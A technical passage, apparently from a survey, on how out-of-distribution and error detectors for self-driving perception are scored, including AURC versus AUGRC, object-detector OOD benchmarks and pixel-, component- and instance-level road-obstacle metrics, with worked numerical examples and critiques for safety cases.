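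The two methods scored almost the same, 404 and 410, on house numbers, another set of new classes. Part of each gap may come from the classifier, since Jaeger and colleagues tuned its training separately for each method.

They also found that rounding can make the softmax baseline look worse than it is. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a very confident classifier's largest probability often rounds to exactly 1, which leaves its most confident predictions tied. Switching to 64 bits raised the baseline's AUROC for detecting this classifier's errors from 85.9% to 94.9%.

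### A correction to AURC

The ranking of monitors A and B above is questionable. Each ordering contains six pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. A ranks the right one first in three pairs and B in only two, so A has the higher AUROC for detecting errors, although both use the same classifier. B has the better AURC because A's most trusted prediction is wrong. That error is the only accepted prediction at the first step, one of two at the second and one of three at the third, so AURC counts it several times.

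Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) fix this in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* by dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions, including rejected ones. They call the result generalized risk, and its average over coverage the AUGRC. A's generalized risk is 20% at the first four steps and 40% at the last, averaging 24%. B's is 0%, 20%, 40%, 40% and 40%, averaging 28%, so A now scores better.

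For a large test set, AUGRC follows from the classifier's accuracy, acc, and the AUROC for detecting its errors:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

The first term shrinks as the monitor's ranking improves, and only the second remains when the ranking is perfect. A classifier with 94% accuracy and an error AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.0074. One with 96% accuracy and an error AUROC of 0.85 has an AUGRC of 0.0066, so the more accurate classifier has fewer undetected errors on average despite its weaker monitor.

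Traub and colleagues compared 13 monitoring scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of them. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, AURC rated one monitor higher even though its classifier was less accurate and its ranking was poorer. A few very confident errors, out of 446, caused this, and they were on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Jaeger and colleagues' main finding, that no score beat the softmax baseline in every test, also holds under AUGRC.

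A vehicle runs at one threshold, so for a safety case the generalized risk at that threshold is more useful than the area under the generalized-risk curve. Generalized risk at threshold λ is the probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted, which equals P(error) × P(no alarm | error). These are the two middle factors in the earlier formula for the hourly rate of hazardous errors. Multiplying their product by the number of objects per hour would give the number of undetected errors per hour if the test counted objects instead of images and matched the mix of conditions on the road.

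It would still count harmless errors the same as dangerous ones. Measures of safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are meant to capture that difference.

### Familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions

The choice between the two targets matters most for images of known classes that look different from the training data, such as sketches given to a model trained on photographs. Researchers call this covariate shift. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes that a detector should accept such an image if the deployed model classifies it correctly and reject it otherwise. Under this rule, a detector should also reject misclassified familiar images and all images of new classes.

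Averly and Chao compared two ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of images in other styles. The standard classifier labeled 36.2% of them correctly, and a more robust one, trained on much more varied images and text, labeled 60.6% correctly. When they tried to reject all these images as OOD using the softmax score, it missed 71.6% of them with the standard classifier and 92.3% with the more robust one. An ordinary OOD test would therefore count the more robust classifier's confidence as a failure of the detector.

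Averly and Chao tested five detectors with several classifiers. For every classifier, the softmax baseline was best at finding misclassified familiar images. It was also generally best on images with a covariate shift. No detector was clearly best on new classes.

Averly and Chao also changed how the threshold is set. The usual rule is to accept 95% of all familiar images, including those the model gets wrong, but they accept 95% of the correctly classified ones. Wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence, so this rule allows a stricter threshold, and with a standard classifier all five detectors missed fewer images of new classes. The extra familiar images it rejects are mostly ones the model misclassified.

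Stricter thresholds also reject more correctly classified inputs when conditions change. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), none of seven detectors could reject a large share of new-class images without also rejecting a large share of correctly classified images with a covariate shift.

### Can a classifier recognise what it has never seen?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of test. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If an airplane shares some of those features, the classifier may confidently classify it as a cat, because its training didn't require it to learn what makes airplanes different.

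Some detectors check whether the features a network computes for an image are far from those it computes for the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on images of dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

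Other detectors, including the softmax baseline, check whether the classifier has low confidence in its choice of label. Confidence can be low for a familiar image, such as one showing objects from two known classes, and high for an image of a class absent from the training data. Across 14 ImageNet models, detectors of this type had an average FPR95 (here a miss rate) of over 60%.

Adding an "anything else" class to the training data can help a classifier recognise unfamiliar inputs, but it can still miss those that resemble the classes it knows. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and an "anything else" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it knew. They point out that in driving the unfamiliar inputs are different every time, so no selection of examples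 is likely to represent them.

Li and colleagues want new methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, whereas Guérin and colleagues want to keep the existing methods and use them to detect model errors. The argument of Li and colleagues may also explain why the softmax baseline does so well at detecting model errors. Uncertainty about which label to assign is a poor sign that an image is unfamiliar, but a good sign that the label may be wrong. For example, flagging an image of two known objects is a false alarm in an OOD test but is often justified in an error test.

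### Why OOD tests keep a purpose

When an object belongs to an unknown class, the two targets coincide, because every prediction is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues therefore count all new-class images as failures. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images in tests of error detection, and note that researchers rarely do. But they object to using OOD labels to define what a monitor should reject.

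Error labels are limited too, because someone has to collect and label the images first. A team can measure how often its monitor catches errors in rain, fog and darkness, but the result is little evidence of how the monitor will handle a sensor fault or an object that nobody thought of. Testing on kinds of images that the team did not use for tuning gives some evidence of how the monitor responds to unexpected inputs.

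That evidence is hard to quantify for a safety case. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that there is no representative dataset of inputs outside a component's intended scope. Developers can still measure a detector's false-alarm rate and compare the detector with others, but they cannot establish what share of all such inputs it would catch.

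Simpler checks can be easier to quantify. In an example from the same work, a component is meant for use in Germany, and half of all out-of-scope cases occur because the vehicle has left the country. If the system detects this 99% of the time, it catches at least 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of out-of-scope cases. A learned OOD detector might catch many of the rest, but the calculation doesn't include them, however high the detector's AUROC.

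## Scoring unknown objects in object detectors

An image classifier always returns a label, so an OOD detector always has a prediction to check. A vehicle often needs an object detector instead, which draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the object detector draws no box around a dog on the road, an OOD detector that scores boxes has nothing to score and raises no alarm. The usual benchmark for OOD detection in object detectors does not count such cases.

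### How the VOS benchmark works

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, introduced a training method for object detectors and a benchmark that later papers adopted. They train an object detector on PASCAL-VOC, everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes, or on BDD-100k, street scenes with ten classes such as car, pedestrian and traffic light. The OOD images come from MS-COCO and OpenImages, two large photo collections. Du and colleagues checked these images by hand to make sure that none showed a known class. The test then runs as follows:

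1. The object detector processes the ID test images (10,000 for BDD-100k) and the OOD images (1,880 from MS-COCO and 1,761 from OpenImages).
2. It discards every box whose confidence is below a fixed threshold.
3. The OOD detector gives each remaining box a score.
4. Each box takes its true label from its image. Every box in an ID image counts as ID, and every box in an OOD image counts as OOD, whatever is inside it.
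5. The benchmark computes AUROC and FPR95 from these scores and labels, with ID as the positive class.

FPR95 is therefore a miss rate for boxes, not for objects. Step 4 saves a lot of labelling because any known-class label the detector assigns in an OOD image with no known classes must be wrong, so nobody has to check what each box surrounds. But an unknown object without a box affects neither metric, and an image without boxes drops out of the test.

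Scores on this benchmark have improved quickly. With BDD-100k as ID data and OpenImages as OOD data, the softmax baseline had an FPR95 of 79.0%. VOS, which trains the network to give high OOD scores to artificial outliers, reduced it to 35.5%. In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) added a small network that takes the object detector's internal features as input. With PASCAL-VOC as ID data, it cut FPR95 on OpenImages from 48.3% to 17.7%. They consider FPR95 a better guide to deployment than AUROC. However, their method leaves the object detector unchanged, so it adds no boxes for unknown objects that the detector missed.

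Du and colleagues say their goal is for any box the system accepts to surround a known object, and that drawing boxes around unknown objects is not their focus. It is therefore a mistake to read a box-level miss rate as the share of unknown objects that the system overlooks.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports how many images are left out of the metrics because the detector draws no box above the confidence threshold. Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, drew no such box in 59% of the OpenImages test images when trained on BDD-100k. AUROC and FPR95 for this combination therefore describe only about 40% of the images. VOS training lowered the share without boxes to 54%. For the other three combinations of ID and OOD data, the ordinary Faster R-CNN drew no box in 27% to 45% of images.

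An OOD detector's score can hide missed objects even in images where the object detector draws a box. In one of their examples, the object detector misses a group of camels but wrongly reports a car elsewhere in the picture. Flagging the false car improves the OOD detector's score, although the camels still have no box.

### Unknown recall and open-set error

Researchers in a neighbouring field, open-set object detection, train object detectors to find unknown objects as well as known ones. Montoya and colleagues add this field's metrics, which use hand-labelled objects, to the benchmark. A predicted box matches an object if the intersection over union of the predicted and hand-drawn boxes is at least 0.5. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The rule does not use the object detector's uncertainty about the box's position.

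Each labelled unknown object is then in one of three groups:

- found (F): a box matches it, and the OOD detector flags the box as unknown;
- confused (C): a box matches it, but the OOD detector accepts the known class on the box;
- ignored (I): no box matches it, which is a perception miss.

The metrics follow from these counts:

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Unknown recall | F / (F + C + I) |
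| Unknown precision | F / (all boxes flagged as unknown) |
| Absolute open-set error (AOSE) | C |
| Normalised open-set error (nOSE) | C / (F + C + I) |

Montoya and colleagues introduced nOSE because AOSE grows with the number of objects in a dataset, which makes datasets hard to compare.

An OOD detector can change whether an unknown object counts as "found" or "confused", but it cannot recover an ignored object, because no box matches it. Unknown recall plus nOSE is the share of unknown objects that have a matching box, so it is also the highest unknown recall any OOD detector could reach with the same boxes.

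Suppose a test has ten unknown objects in its OOD images and 20 boxes in its ID images. Detector A draws boxes around two of the unknown objects and one around a shadow, and all three get higher OOD scores than every ID box. Detector B draws boxes around six of the unknown objects and the same shadow. Its boxes on the shadow and four of the objects score above every ID box, while its other two boxes score above only ten of the 20 ID boxes. The threshold λ lets 19 of the 20 ID boxes pass.

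| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Box-level AUROC | 100% | 86% |
| FPR95 (misses among boxes) | 0% | 29% |
| Objects found | 2 | 4 |
| Objects confused (AOSE) | 0 | 2 |
| Objects ignored | 8 | 4 |
| Unknown recall | 20% | 40% |
| Unknown precision | 67% | 80% |
| nOSE | 0% | 20% |

A has perfect scores on both benchmark metrics but misses eight objects out of ten. B scores worse on both but finds twice as many objects as A. B's two misclassified objects are also errors, but they may do less harm than missed ones, since a car that misclassifies a dog as a person still brakes for it.

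### Near and far unknown objects

Montoya and colleagues first cleaned the benchmark. They found that the earlier check had missed people or parts of people in 106 OOD images and dining tables, a PASCAL-VOC class, in 142. They removed such images, added new ones and sorted the images by how much the unknown objects resemble the known classes. For object detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC, a leopard is "near" because cats are a known class, and objects that don't resemble any known class are "far". The OOD images for BDD-100k resemble its street scenes even less, so they form a "farther" group.

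The tests used three types of object detector with a range of OOD scores. In the near splits, the systems found about 14% of unknown objects on average. In the farther splits, they found about 3% with OOD scores that use the object detector's final output, and about 9% with scores based only on its internal features. AUROC and FPR95 barely differed between the near and farther splits.

This is clearest in the results for a Faster R-CNN detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, with an OOD score that measures the detector's uncertainty between the known classes. The last column is 100% minus the sum of unknown recall and nOSE.

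| OOD split | AUROC | FPR95 | Unknown recall | nOSE | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, near | 87.4% | 44.8% | 26.1% | 14.3% | 59.6% |
| MS-COCO, far | 84.5% | 55.0% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80.3% |
| OpenImages, near | 82.8% | 56.2% | 16.9% | 15.9% | 67.2% |
| OpenImages, far | 83.7% | 52.1% | 6.9% | 5.4% | 87.7% |

On OpenImages, both benchmark metrics are slightly better for far objects, yet the system finds fewer than half as many of them as near objects. In image classification, near classes are usually harder. An object detector learns to draw boxes around things that look like its known classes and to treat everything else as background, so it is more likely to draw a box around a leopard than around an object unlike any known class. It is also more likely to confuse the leopard with a known class.

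The drop to 3% in the farther splits is harder to interpret because the object detectors' training data changed along with the distance between known and unknown classes.

The old and new metrics differ most for RT-DETR, a newer object detector, when trained on BDD-100k and tested on OpenImages. With the Mahalanobis distance as the OOD score, it had an AUROC of 99.7% and an FPR95 of 1.1%, but its unknown recall was 14.9% and its nOSE rounded to zero. The OOD detector therefore flagged nearly every unknown object that had a box, but about 85% of unknown objects had no box. Unknown precision was 12.4%, so about seven in eight flagged boxes matched no labelled unknown object.

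AUROC is somewhat useful as a guide to open-set performance. Across all their results, Montoya and colleagues found correlations of 0.56 to 0.70 in absolute value between the benchmark metrics and most of the open-set metrics, but no correlation with unknown precision.

### Mislabelled boxes in the benchmark

In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) also found known objects in the OOD images. They searched the OpenImages test set with an object detector that recognises over 500 categories, and found at least one known object in 104 of 1,852 images. Those 104 images held 220 known objects, about 13% of everything the tested detectors had found in the set.

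This error makes OOD detectors look worse than they are, because the benchmark counts a miss when an OOD detector correctly accepts a car in a supposedly OOD image. Suppose 13% of the boxes contain known objects, the OOD detector accepts 95% of those, and its true miss rate is 50%. The reported FPR95 is then 0.87 × 50% + 0.13 × 95% ≈ 56%. Wu and colleagues found that the mislabelled images raised FPR95 by 9.9 percentage points for PASCAL-VOC and 5.6 for BDD-100k.

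The ID images have the opposite fault, because some contain unknown objects that nobody labelled. Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD-100k test images and 8.7% of the PASCAL-VOC test images contain such objects. If the object detector draws a box around a camel in an ID image, the benchmark counts the box as ID, and records a false alarm if the OOD detector flags it. The threshold has to let 95% of the boxes counted as ID pass, so boxes like this one raise it, and more unknown objects get through in the test.

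In the earlier FPR95 example with normal distributions, suppose that 4% of the inputs used to calibrate the first detector are really OOD. To pass 95% of the mixture, its threshold has to rise from 0.329 to about 0.38. The miss rate then rises from 24% to 43%, and the false-alarm rate on genuine ID inputs falls from 5% to 2.8%. Wu and colleagues estimate that unknown objects make up about 4% of all objects in BDD-100k, but their share of the boxes may be smaller, since object detectors ignore many of them.

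Odd-looking members of known classes, such as birds with rare shapes or colours in PASCAL-VOC, also raise the threshold. Removing these outliers lowered the FPR95 of one OOD detector from 53.8% to 44.7%. Wu and colleagues recommend testing with and without them. A safety case needs the result with the outliers included, because a car will meet odd-looking vehicles and pedestrians.

### The hallucination count

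Wu and colleagues propose a different measure, the number of "hallucinations", which is ideally zero. A hallucination is a box that the object detector draws in an OOD image with a confidence of at least 0.25 and that the OOD detector, if there is one, does not flag. For this test they built two new sets of 1,000 images each, one with objects that resemble the known classes and one with objects that do not, along with some empty backgrounds.

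They reduce the count by changing the object detector itself. They collect about 2,000 images of objects that resemble the known classes but don't belong to them, and continue training the object detector to treat these objects as background. They then add KNN, an OOD detector that compares a box's features with those of boxes from the training data. The combination cut hallucinations by 91% in YOLOv10, a fast object detector, trained on BDD-100k. It also cut them by 91% in Faster R-CNN and by 82% in RT-DETR. In YOLOv10, the extra training lowered mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for object detectors, by about one percentage point.

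The YOLOv10 counts for both image sets together show where the reduction comes from:

| System | Accepted boxes (hallucinations) | Boxes flagged as unknown | Total boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,367 | none | 1,367 |
| Original + KNN | 734 | 633 | 1,367 |
| Retrained | 218 | none | 218 |
| Retrained + KNN | 127 | 91 | 218 |

KNN alone turns 633 wrong labels into warnings. Retraining removes 1,149 boxes and reduces the number of warnings from 633 to 91. An object detector that ignored every unknown object would have a perfect hallucination count but an unknown recall of zero.

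Whether the missing boxes matter depends on what was in them. Wu and colleagues show that some hallucinations come from background such as trees, where drawing no box is correct and avoids needless braking, while others surround real animals. They retrained an object detector on 100 images of horses, and the number of horses it labelled as pedestrians in the remaining images fell from over 1,000 to about 300. If retraining removes the box, the car loses a reason to brake and needs another sensor or program to detect the horse. The hallucination count cannot distinguish background from real animals because it does not compare boxes with labelled objects.

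### Problems with the open-set metrics

Open-set metrics do make that comparison, but they depend on complete labels. Montoya and colleagues acknowledge that their OOD images contain unlabelled unknown objects. If the system correctly flags one of these, its unknown precision falls, and if it misses one, its unknown recall does not change. The low precision of RT-DETR above may partly reflect missing labels. AUROC and FPR95 don't require labels for individual objects, so Montoya and colleagues keep them alongside the new metrics.

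The results also depend on the object detector's confidence threshold. Montoya and colleagues use the value that gives the best accuracy on known classes. A lower threshold would keep more boxes, including some around unknown objects, so unknown recall could rise, but the object detector would also report more objects that are not there. Papers that choose different thresholds are therefore hard to compare. AUROC and FPR95 also depend on the threshold, though less visibly, because they include only the boxes that pass it. For a safety case, unknown recall's dependence on the threshold is useful because the metric describes one operating point, set by the confidence threshold and λ together.

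A more serious limitation for driving is that unknown recall counts every object equally. The near split from MS-COCO includes bears and zebras, but also forks, carrots and bowls. A detector that missed every animal could still have a fairly good unknown recall if it found the cutlery. If a detector has an unknown recall of 14% on everyday photographs, the share of dangerous obstacles a car would miss could therefore be higher or lower than 86%, depending on which objects are in its path.

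### Training an object detector to find unknown objects

Street-scene tests come closer to the objects that matter. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) uses images in which known and unknown objects appear together. Its main metric is average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold varies, averaged over ten intersection-over-union thresholds for matching, from 0.5 to 0.95. It does not report AUROC or FPR95, because these require separate ID and OOD sets.

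Like Wu and colleagues' retraining, SynOE-OD trains the object detector on unknown objects, but it labels them as an additional class, "unknown", instead of as background. An image generator paints unusual objects, such as a penguin, into street scenes. A second model checks that each object is there and draws a tight box around it. Some of the 90 types of painted objects also occur in the test images, but removing those types from training lowered average precision by at most 1.5 points for one of the object detectors.

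On RoadObstacle, a set of images with small objects on the road, the best version reached an average precision of 57.6%, against 48.5% for the strongest earlier method. Ilyas and colleagues also counted how many of the labelled unknown objects each system found. They compared SynOE-OD with VOS and with an object detector trained only on known classes. For that last detector, they treated every box as a detection of an unknown object. The number of false boxes is in brackets.

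| Test set | Unknown objects | Known classes only | VOS | SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 25.5% (144) | 2.9% (17) | 85.2% (471) |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 28.7% (3,932) | 17.3% (921) | 64.6% (2,565) |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 60.9% (6,772) | 39.8% (2,359) | 57.3% (1,222) |

The column for known classes shows the limit of adding an OOD detector afterwards. On RoadObstacle, the ordinary object detector drew boxes around only a quarter of the obstacles, so even a perfect OOD detector working on those boxes would miss the other three quarters. Training with unknown objects raised that limit but lowered average precision on known classes by 1.6 points. A model that scores every pixel avoids the limit because every obstacle receives a score.

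On RoadAnomaly, which contains photographs from the web, the ordinary object detector found slightly more objects than SynOE-OD, but it also produced over five times as many false boxes. On RoadObstacle, 471 of the 945 boxes that SynOE-OD labelled as unknown matched no unknown object. The base-rate effect would probably make that share much higher in ordinary driving.

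## Scoring road obstacles by pixel and by object

In road-obstacle benchmarks, the OOD detector scores every pixel of the camera image, so it does not need an object detector to draw a box first. Most published results for these benchmarks are also measured per pixel, but a car has to avoid whole objects.

### Three benchmarks

For *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) filmed 112 video sequences of items such as pallets, tyres and balls lying on the road, and labelled the obstacles pixel by pixel in 2,104 frames. They first scored methods with an ROC curve over pixels, but noted that it favours objects that cover a large part of the image. They therefore also measured the average share of an obstacle that a method covers, weighting every obstacle equally, and plotted it against the number of false detections per frame. Their best methods covered about 40% of the average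 obstacle at three false detections per frame.

A detection in this measure is a "stixel", a narrow upright strip of the image. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) calls the measure very method-specific. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), Blum, Sarlin and colleagues went back to counting pixels. They relabelled part of Lost and Found and pasted animals, furniture and other objects into Cityscapes street scenes.

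*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced two further test sets. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 web photographs with unknown objects anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images of obstacles on the road, and its scoring ignores everything outside the road. The paper reports both pixel metrics and metrics that count connected regions.

### What the pixel metrics measure

These benchmarks treat obstacle pixels as positive, so FPR95 is the false-alarm rate among ordinary pixels. Pixel-level average precision (AP) is AUPR computed with each pixel as a separate case.

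Blum and colleagues rank methods by AP because ordinary pixels far outnumber obstacle pixels. RoadObstacle21 has about 330 ordinary road pixels for each obstacle pixel, so an FPR95 of 1% means a precision of only 23%. AUROC barely reflects such differences in precision. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, *OoDDINO* (2025) raised AP from its baseline's 70.6% to 93.1%, but AUROC only from 99.39% to 99.42%.

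AP still gives large obstacles more weight. The obstacles in RoadObstacle21 range from 18 to 77,435 pixels, so the largest has the same weight as about 4,300 of the smallest.

Suppose an image shows 800,000 pixels of empty road, a pallet of 9,800 pixels and a brick of 200. Detector A flags the whole pallet, none of the brick and 16 separate 50-pixel patches of empty road. Detector B flags 80% of the pallet, 80% of the brick and one 800-pixel patch of empty road.

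| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel recall | 98% | 80% |
| Pixel precision | 92% | 91% |
| Pixel false-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Obstacles found | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| False obstacles | 16 | 1 |

A is better or equal on every pixel measure, but it misses the brick and reports 16 obstacles that don't exist. FPR95 may not reflect the missed brick, because the pallet alone accounts for more than 95% of the obstacle pixels.

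### Counting regions instead of pixels

Chan and colleagues group neighbouring obstacle pixels into components, and do the same with the pixels a detector flags. Their default procedure has six steps:

1. Set the pixel threshold λ to the value with the best pixel-level F1 on the test set. F1 is a combined score for precision and recall.
2. Join neighbouring flagged pixels into segments, and discard segments smaller than 50 pixels (500 for RoadAnomaly21).
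3. For each real obstacle, compute the adjusted intersection over union, sIoU = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|. Here k is the set of the obstacle's pixels, P is the set of pixels in all predicted segments that touch it, and A is the set of pixels belonging to other obstacles.
4. For each predicted segment, compute the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its pixels that lie on an obstacle.
5. Choose an overlap threshold τ. An obstacle counts as found (TP) if its sIoU is above τ and as missed (FN) otherwise. A segment counts as false (FP) if its PPV is τ or lower. The score is then F1(τ) = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP).
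6. Average F1(τ) over the eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05.

In the example above, A finds one obstacle, misses the other and produces 16 false segments, so its F1 is 2/19, or 11%. B finds both obstacles and produces one false segment, so its F1 is 4/5, or 80%. Neither score changes with τ within the range.

Removing A from the union in step 3 matters when obstacles are close together. If one segment covers two equal-sized crates a pixel apart, ordinary intersection over union is about 0.5 for each crate, but sIoU is close to 1. Chan and colleagues justify this by arguing that, for driving, identifying which regions are blocked matters more than counting the objects in them.

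The first two steps use information that a developer would not have before deployment. Step 1 needs the test labels, and step 2 takes its size limits from the smallest labelled obstacles. The size filter has a large effect on the scores. Maximized entropy, the best method in the original comparison, trains the network to be uncertain about objects from another dataset. Without the filter, its false segments on RoadObstacle21 rose from 158 to 758 at τ = 0.5, and its mean F1 fell from 54.2% to 30.3%.

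The filter also lowers scores on the smallest obstacles. A segment that covers the 18-pixel obstacle and no other must have at least 50 pixels to be kept, so its sIoU is at most 18/50 = 0.36. Even the best possible detection therefore counts as a miss at eight of the eleven overlap thresholds.

### Where the two rankings disagree

Detectors that score higher by pixel usually score higher by component too. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) introduces ISSU, a collection of road scenes with one test set of still images and one of video clips. A linear fit on pixel AP explained 84% of the variation in component F1 on one set and 86% on the other. The paper suggests that the wide range of object sizes in ISSU explains the agreement.

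The table below shows clear exceptions, however. It pairs methods from Chan and colleagues' tests, the ISSU still images, and a November 2023 leaderboard reproduced in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024). In each pair, the second method has a lower AP or a worse FPR95 than the first, but a higher mean F1.

| Test set | Method | Pixel AP | FPR95 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
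| RoadObstacle21 | Image resynthesis | 37.2% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| | Road inpainting | 52.6% | 47.1% | 40.2% |
| Lost and Found | Image resynthesis | 57.1% | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| | ODIN | 51.0% | 30.7% | 38.1% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | RbA | 94.5% | 4.6% | 51.9% |
| | ContMAV | 90.2% | 3.8% | 63.6% |
| ISSU, road obstacles | PixOOD | 92.3% | 5.1% | 28.0% |
| | UNO | 66.3% | 90.8% | 38.5% |

Road inpainting erases patches of road, fills them in with a neural network, and compares the result with the original image. On RoadObstacle21 it ranked ninth of 11 methods by FPR95, but at τ = 0.25 it missed only 79 of the 388 obstacles, the fewest of any method. Maximized entropy, which had the best AP and FPR95, missed 136. However, road inpainting produced 580 false segments, compared with 151 for maximized entropy.

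A few very hard obstacles can cause a poor FPR95. If a detector scores them like ordinary road, the threshold has to fall a long way to reach 95% recall, and much of the road is then flagged too. The ISSU paper shows this for RbA and UNO trained on Cityscapes. Both catch 80% of obstacle pixels at a false-alarm rate of 15% or less, but recall then stalls until the threshold is much lower. FPR95 can therefore reveal missed obstacles if they make up more than 5% of the obstacle pixels.

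Mean F1 can also be misleading. UNO's average PPV is 67.9% against PixOOD's 27.3%, but its average sIoU is only 29.0% against 58.9%. UNO scores higher on mean F1 with more precise segments, although PixOOD covers more of the obstacles. A safety case needs separate measures of precision and coverage, because a missed obstacle and a false one have different consequences.

### Scoring individual objects

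Component scoring treats touching objects as one. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relabelled the existing test sets so that each object has its own outline. In the 100 images of RoadAnomaly21, the count rose from 262 components to 739 objects, partly because of flocks of sheep. The distinction hardly affects braking for a stationary pile of boxes, but a car needs to tell sheep apart to predict where each one will go.

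Their main metric is instance-level AP, which is the average precision that Ilyas and colleagues used for bounding boxes, applied to object outlines. Unlike pixel AP, it gives a box far down the road the same weight as a nearby cow.

A detector's pixel AP can be far higher than its instance AP, as Mask2Anomaly's results on RoadObstacle21 show. He, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a pixel AP of 93.3% for it in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*. In OoDIS, its instance AP is 17.2%, or 28.4% when an overlap of 0.5 counts as a match. The tests differ slightly because OoDIS uses 412 images instead of 327, but much of the gap comes from having to separate and outline each object.

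The best method in OoDIS, UGainS, passes points from suspicious regions to a general-purpose segmentation model, which then outlines the objects. Its lead over Mask2Anomaly depends on object size:

| Object size in pixels | Instance AP, UGainS | Instance AP, Mask2Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 34.4% | 30.3% |
| Over 10,000 | 17.4% | 32.2% |

Nekrasov and colleagues also tested the methods with boxes instead of outlines. UGainS had an average recall of 41% with up to 100 boxes per image. They conclude that most objects remain overlooked, but this is too strong because the average includes overlap thresholds up to 0.95, at which a slightly misplaced box counts as a miss.

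### Results in 2025 and 2026

Pixel scores on the older test sets are now close to the best possible. VL-Anomaly, a method by He and colleagues, compares image regions with text descriptions of the known classes. It reached a pixel AP of 95.1% and an FPR95 of 3.5% on RoadAnomaly21. OoDDINO has an FPR95 of 0.06% on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes.

Object-level scores are lower than pixel-level scores and vary more. The ISSU paper lists the best result that any method had achieved on each road-obstacle test, so the values in a row may come from different methods.

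| Test set | Best pixel AP | Best FPR95 | Best mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | 95.1% | 0.1% | 75.0% |
| Lost and Found | 89.2% | 0.6% | 61.7% |
| ISSU, still images | 95.8% | 1.2% | 41.5% |
| ISSU, video clips | 83.1% | 10.1% | 31.1% |

The best AP on RoadObstacle21 and on the ISSU still images is almost the same, but the best F1 is 75.0% on one and 41.5% on the other. A reader who saw only AP would think detectors did about equally well on both tests. Some recent papers still report only pixel metrics. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, compares methods on the SegmentMeIfYouCan validation images by AP and FPR95 alone.

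Instance-level results depend heavily on what a method may use in training. *Prior2Former* (2025), which uses neither examples of unknown objects nor an extra segmentation model, reached an instance AP of 8.2% on the OoDIS validation images, compared with 0.6% for an earlier method under the same restrictions. Box detection has improved much more, from a box AP of 8.1% for UGainS on RoadObstacle21 in 2024 to 57.6% for the later SynOE-OD on a RoadObstacle test set with the same number of objects.

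### Distance and position

None of these scores shows how far away an obstacle was when the detector found it. The Lost and Found camera has a focal length of 2,300 pixels, so an object's height in the image is 2,300 × (height / distance). A box 30 cm high and wide covers about 1,190 pixels at 20 metres but 48 at 100 metres. Pixel metrics therefore give the near view 25 times the weight of the far one, although a car that detects the box at 100 metres has much more room to brake. Component metrics would count both views equally, but the 50-pixel filter discards even an exact detection of the far one.

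Results by image size are only a rough substitute for results by distance, since an obstacle that covers 200 pixels can be a nearby brick or a distant fridge. Lidar measures distance directly, but pooled scores can hide how performance varies with distance. *ReinSeg* (2026), which presents a detector that combines lidar and cameras, pools all lidar points between 2.5 and 50 metres in its scores. At 100 km/h, a car covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds.

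*ReinSeg* makes false alarms easier to judge by reporting FPR95 as a number of points as well as a percentage. Its test has 1,960 lidar scans, and each scan has an average of 99,000 points, about 45 of which belong to unknown objects. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 990 false points per scan.

The benchmarks account for an obstacle's position only roughly. RoadObstacle21 ignores everything off the road. The ISSU annotators marked objects within two metres of the road that were likely to damage a vehicle or make it change course. An obstacle in the next lane still counts as much as one straight ahead. Working out which misses can cause a collision also requires the car's path and speed.

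### Persistence and hours of driving

The pixel and component metrics score each frame separately, so they don't show whether a detector keeps missing the same obstacle from one frame to the next. Researchers could measure how long each obstacle goes undetected using Lost and Found, which has video with labels on every tenth frame, or ISSU, which has 103 clips with about ten labelled frames each.

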